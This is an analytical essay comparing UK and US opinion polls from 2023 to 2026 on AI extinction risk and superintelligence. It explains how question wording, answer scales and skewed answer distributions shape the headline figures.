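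Not everyone who opposed superintelligence wanted to slow AI development, either. When Public First asked British adults about the pace of advanced AI, 40% wanted to slow its development, 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. Only 17% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research.

Public First then asked people how likely various consequences would be if "we succeeded" in developing a superintelligence in the next thirty years.

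| Likely consequence if superintelligence is built | UK 2024 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| It would actively seek to destroy human civilisation | 38% | 40% |
| It would radically speed up economic growth | 27% | 30% |
| It would bring an end to war | 16% | 18% |

In Public First's polling, 70% of British adults thought people would use a superintelligence to create new weapons, and 47% of Americans thought it would seek power for itself. In both countries, more people expected it to try to destroy civilisation than expected it to produce an economic boom.

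The 38% and 40% come from a question that assumed someone had built a superintelligence, so they don't measure how many people expect AI to attack humanity. A person who thought superintelligence would never be built could still answer "likely". The question also covered only an attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

This helps explain why far fewer people (24% in the UK and 22% in the US) put the risk of extinction above 10%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds a superintelligence in the next hundred years, a 60% chance that it would then try to destroy civilisation, and a one-in-three chance that such an attempt would lead to extinction. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3, or 10%. That person would count among the 38% but not the 24%, without contradicting themselves.

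## What the numbers show, tested against other polls

Wride and his co-authors mostly report results. They interpret the extinction figures in only three remarks, all in the 2023 UK report by Dupont and colleagues. They write that many people are "starting to take seriously" the chance that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They put AI in a "different tier" from war and climate change, and they call the answers of people who dismissed the extinction risk "not necessarily reassuring". Wride doesn't appear to have commented on the AI polls on his own in an interview or article.

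The word "starting" had the least evidence, since a single poll can't show a change and the report gives no earlier figure. "Take seriously" is harder to judge because it could mean only that people see more than a negligible chance of extinction, or that they also worry about it and want politicians to act. Other polls suggest that many people see a real chance of extinction, but that few of them give it much thought.

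### Whether AI is in a "different tier"

In the 2023 UK poll, 83% of adults were worried about a major international war, 79% about nuclear war, 78% about terrorism and 77% about climate change. For AI, 49% were worried and 46% were not, which put worry about AI 28 points below worry about climate change. In the US the gap was only ten points, because Americans worried more about AI than the British did and less about climate change.

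AI's ranking also depends on whether people rate each danger separately or have to choose between them. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans to rate nine possible causes of human extinction, one at a time. In Britain, YouGov has asked people to pick up to three causes from a list. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down, without a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years.

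| Poll | What people did | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI | Asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, UK 2023 | Rated each danger | 79% | 77% | 49% | Below AI |
| Public First, US 2023 | Rated each danger | 77% | 66% | 56% | 43% |
| YouGov, US 2023 | Rated each cause of extinction | 66% | 52% | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, UK 2023 | Picked up to three from a list | 55% | 38% | 17% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, UK 2024 | Wrote down three | 42% | 58% | 9% | 25% |

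Elsey and Moss's categories are slightly wider than the column headings, since they count other weapons of mass destruction with nuclear war and solar flares with asteroids. When people rate dangers separately, more worry about AI than about asteroids, and about two-thirds as many worry about AI as about nuclear war. When they have to choose, they mention AI less often than asteroids and less than a third as often as nuclear war. In April 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) let Americans choose only one threat, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI, the fewest for any specific threat listed.

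When a poll asks people to rate each threat separately, they can say they worry about all of them. A tenth of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion. AI scores high on such questions because many people find it somewhat worrying, though few think it is the worst threat.

This fits the reason doubters most often gave Public First, which was that something else was more likely to destroy civilisation. Few Americans seem to expect the technology to fail, either. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and only 15% thought it not at all likely. That supports the "not necessarily reassuring" remark, although people can be right that a risk is low even when their reason for thinking so is poor.

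### How one set of answers gives several headlines

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated that the average answer among US adults was 26%, the median about 15% and the most common answer about 1%, and that about 13% would say exactly zero.

These figures summarize the same answers but differ because the distribution is skewed, with many answers near zero and a long tail of high ones. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 70 and 80%. The average is 26%, the median is 15% and the most common answer is 1%. A journalist could truthfully report that people put the risk at about one in four on average, that half of them put it at 15% or lower, or that the most common answer was 1 in 100. Six of the ten gave at least 10%, so "most people see a significant risk" would also be true.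 If the most worried person had said 100% instead of 80%, the average would rise to 28% and the other figures would stay the same.

Public First's American answers in March 2023 were skewed in the same way but were much lower. Among people who gave odds, the median was 1% and the average was about 14%. A median of 15% implies that at least half of American adults would pass Public First's 10% threshold, compared with 36% of those who gave odds in March.

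The public mood may have shifted in those three months, but the questions probably explain more of the gap. Rethink Priorities also showed its respondents the new statement by AI researchers and executives on extinction risk and asked whether they agreed with it, which presents extinction as something serious people worry about. Public First's list of answers went down to 1 in 10,000 and had three options below 1 in 10, which makes small numbers look normal. Rethink Priorities used a scale from 0 to 100, on which 10% looks low. It expected the responses to be very sensitive to the wording and the options, and doubted that everyone who gave a probability understood what it implied.

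Its April poll, which offered answers in words instead of numbers, found that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The 22% is close to Public First's 26%, but this is partly luck. Public First asked about a period twice as long, and many people would call a 10% chance "slightly likely", which didn't count towards the 22%. In the same month, a YouGov poll set no time limit, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity.

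Polls have differed widely even on simpler questions about AI. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots, and it offered fewer answer options than Rethink Priorities did.

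### How much people think about it

Elsey and Moss's 9% is probably the best measure of how many British people think of AI unprompted when someone mentions extinction. It is about half the 17% who picked AI from YouGov's list, even though most of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers and YouGov's averaged about two, which should have raised the unprompted figure. Climate change did score higher in Elsey and Moss's survey, at 58% compared with 38% in YouGov's. An earlier unprompted survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, got similar results for AI, with about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people naming it.

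Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Rethink Priorities' April poll gives indirect evidence on the second explanation. People guessed how many *other* Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% thought so themselves. The gap could mean that some people hid their own fear but attributed it to others, or that people overestimated how worried everyone else is. Since there isn't much reason to be embarrassed in an online form, it seems more likely that AI didn't occur to most people.

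Everyday worry was low as well. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. But it had no comparable figures for other issues, and daily worry about pandemics or nuclear war might be just as rare. The AI risk that most worried British adults in 2024 was someone using fake images or videos to damage a person's reputation, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024).

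The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows the clearest contrast between belief and priority. The American magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority, so most of the 6% probably chose it for other reasons, such as jobs.

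"Don't care" is too strong, however. Few voters would list even nuclear war among their top two issues, and someone may think extinction is likely but see nothing a politician could do about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, compares the issue with abortion. Polls already showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

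There is some evidence that AI could affect votes before any crisis. Public First polled 2,035 Americans for POLITICO in April 2026 and asked them about hypothetical election contests. BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* reports that they were less likely to back candidates supported by groups pushing for looser AI rules than those supported by groups calling for tighter ones. Real candidates also have a party and a record, so the effect on an actual election would probably be smaller.

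### How firmly people hold these views

Two YouGov polls in April 2023 came close to an experiment on how survey design affects concern about AI extinction. The first, of 20,810 American adults, found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that the survey had already asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore polled another 1,000 people without those prompts. The second poll asked about human extinction in general first, listed AI with eight other causes, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10% did. It found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the combined share was 46% in both polls.

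Such close agreement is evidence against the idea that people say whatever the previous question suggests. It also makes it less likely that the earlier mentions of drones and robot soldiers in Public First's survey inflated its extinction figure by much. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was similarly steady in the second YouGov poll, at between 57% and 61% whichever of three wordings people saw. Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry about AI hardly changed between April and June 2023, even though the statement on extinction risk came out in between.

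Identical totals can hide changes in individual answers, though. If everyone answered at random with a 46% chance of saying "concerned", every large poll would find about 46%. To check whether individuals' answers were stable, pollsters would have to question the same people twice, and none of these pollsters did. But the answers do reflect something about the people who gave them, because random answers would look the same in every group and these didn't. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Public First found an age gap in the same direction. Among frequent users of AI tools, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

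People's answers about extinction don't look much like worked-out opinions. In YouGov's second poll, only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, yet 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end. YouGov calls this inconsistency the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating a specific event as more likely than a general one that includes it. Young adults were inconsistent in another way. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, younger people were more likely to see some chance of extinction from AI, but in June those aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree that reducing that risk should be a global priority.

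Rethink Priorities warned in April that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", which people give only because a pollster asked. That seems partly right, since many people probably have a fairly stable feeling that AI is or isn't dangerous and turn it into whatever kind of answer the pollster asks for. When YouGov changed the questions around its main one but kept the same scale, the result stayed about the same. When the scale changes from odds to percentages or words, the result can easily double.

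### What has changed since 2024

Public First polled on the subject again in September 2026, surveying 2,064 American adults online for POLITICO. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

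Other pollsters also found widespread unease that autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned about a threat to human survival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought so. These figures are much higher than Public First's 22% for 2024, but they mostly measure other things.

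| Poll | Question | Result | Comparable with the extinction question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Percentage chance of extinction by 2100 | Median about 15% | Roughly, but on a different scale |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood of extinction within fifty years | 22% at least moderately likely | Partly: words, shorter period |
| The Argument, 2026 | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely | Partly: words, voters only |
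| Public First for POLITICO, September 2026 | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | Partly: words, apparently no time limit |
| Elsey and Moss, 2024 | Three likeliest causes of extinction | 9% named AI | No: shows what comes to mind |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Concern about human survival | 73% concerned | No: people can worry about unlikely events |
| Scripps News, 2026 | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | No: may reflect jobs or other harms |

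Picking pairs of polls from different firms can produce almost any trend. YouGov found that 44% thought extinction likely in 2023, and The Argument found 27% in 2026, which would suggest that fear had fallen sharply. The POLITICO poll suggests that it has risen sharply.

The POLITICO poll is the most useful of the later ones because Public First ran it with the same method and about as many people as in 2023. In March 2023, 7% of Americans put the chance of extinction at more than 1 in 2. In 2026, 17% chose the strictest category, "almost certain", which should mean a much higher chance than that. The comparison is rough because some people use the phrase loosely, and the question set no time limit, so they could have been thinking of the distant future. But the share at the extreme end probably grew. The 63% figure is less useful because a "moderate" risk could mean 5% or 40%.

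YouGov provides better evidence of change because it has repeated the same question. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. So at least part of the American rise seems real, and it has made the issue more political. Public First found no party divide in 2023, but in its 2026 poll 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. The two groups were equally likely to call extinction almost certain. Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, which may have kept some of his supporters from becoming more worried.

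There is less evidence from Britain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* points in the same direction, but worry about AI's "impact" could be about jobs or misinformation rather than extinction.

The timing of the POLITICO poll may also have raised its figures. In the days before it, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Some of the fear Public First measured may fade once the warnings leave the news.
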